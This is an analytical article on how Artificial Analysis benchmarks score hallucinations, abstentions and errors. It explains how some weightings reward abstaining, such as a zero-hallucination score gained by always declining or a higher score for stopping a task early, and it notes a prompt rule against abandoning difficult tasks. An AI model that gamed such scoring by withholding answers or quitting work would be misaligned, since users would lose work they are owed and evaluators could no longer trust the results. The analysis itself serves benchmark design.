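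Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its share of wrong answers also depends on its accuracy. Fable 5.2 held the first three places at different reasoning settings, the third with a Net Score of 64. Carbon ranked below all three, so its accuracy can't have been much above 66%. This means that between about 1% and 4% of its replies were wrong, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2.

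Which of the two is more useful depends on how harmful a mistake is. If Carbon had an accuracy of 50%, it would give 2 wrong answers per 100 questions and have a Net Score of 48, well behind Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score 44, slightly ahead of Fable 5.2.

### A correct answer that lowers the score

Artificial Analysis is best known for its Intelligence Index, a single figure that combines results from several tests. It added AA-Omniscience to the index in January 2026. The Decoder reported that the same update removed MMLU-Pro and two other older tests. The index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components instead of the Net Score, and subtracts the hallucination rate from 100% so that higher is better. Artificial Analysis (2026) published new weights in June and changed them again in the autumn.

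| Intelligence Index | Weight of accuracy | Weight of hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0, January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Version 4.1, June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| Version 5.0.1, autumn 2026 | 10% | 5% |

The test's total weight has risen from 12.5% to 15%, but the part that depends on hallucination has fallen slightly. The combination also creates an incentive that the Net Score doesn't.

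Let A be a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate. Under the autumn weights, the test contributes 10A + 5(1 − H) points, out of a possible 15. Suppose the model now answers one more question that it had declined, with a chance p of being right. A right answer raises A. It also takes the question out of the group over which H is calculated, so the model's existing mistakes make up a larger share of what is left. For a single extra answer on a large test, the expected contribution rises only if

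$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-A) + (1-H)}.$$

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| 40% | 50% | 59% |
| 60% | 50% | 77% |
| 79% | 57% | above 100% |

The last row has Fable 5.2's figures. A break-even confidence above 100% means that the model loses points by answering even when it is certain to be right. Per 100 questions, it has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 other replies, which earn 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. Turning one abstention into a right answer would give it 80 right, 12 wrong and 8 others, and lower its score to 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00.

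A measure of knowledge should not go down when a model answers one more question correctly, even though the loss is far too small for a developer to notice in the headline figure and correcting a wrong answer still raises the score. Using the Net Score in the Intelligence Index would remove the problem, since every right answer adds the same amount to the Net Score. It would also remove the 5 points that a program can now get for a hallucination rate of zero by always abstaining.

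### The older benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues asked for changes to existing tests, but AA-Omniscience is a new one. The scoring of the older benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs has changed very little.

The company usually scores models on whether their first answer is correct, including on several of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey or their successors. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index. Its prompt still asks for a confidence score, but the reported results are plain accuracy. IFBench, a newer test of the same kind as IFEval, awards points when a reply passes automatic checks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are no longer in the index. MMLU-Pro rewards guessing, and one of its replacements, AA-Omniscience, partly discourages it.

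Some newer tests of longer tasks give no credit to work that contains a serious error. In Harvey LAB-AA, a model writes legal documents, such as memos, and three other models judge them. In version 1.1, a document that contains a material hallucination scores zero even if it meets every requirement. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to real software as SWE-bench does, gives zero to any change that fails an essential check.

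Cancelling credit deters errors less than deducting points would. A memo that cites an invented court case scores zero, the same as submitting no memo, so a model loses nothing by submitting one even when its confidence is low. The rule does favor leaving a doubtful claim out of an otherwise good memo, provided that no requirement depends on the claim.

AutomationBench-AA has models carry out office tasks in simulated business software. It gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but zero for the whole task if the model breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. As with an error penalty, a model can therefore score higher by stopping early. It scores 50% if it stops after completing half of the objectives, but zero if it completes them all and breaks a safeguard along the way.

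Other tests let models abstain but discourage it. In AA-Briefcase, the largest knowledge-work test in the Intelligence Index, a model can abandon a task it has concluded is impossible, but the prompt forbids doing so just to avoid a difficult task.

In announcing *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis justified treating these tasks differently by arguing that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt which might fail is useful in other work, such as programming a new feature. This argument is convincing where a failure is obvious, because a programmer can run the tests and easily discard a bad change. It is weaker for a change that passes the available tests and breaks something later, or for a legal memo whose reader has no time to look up every case.
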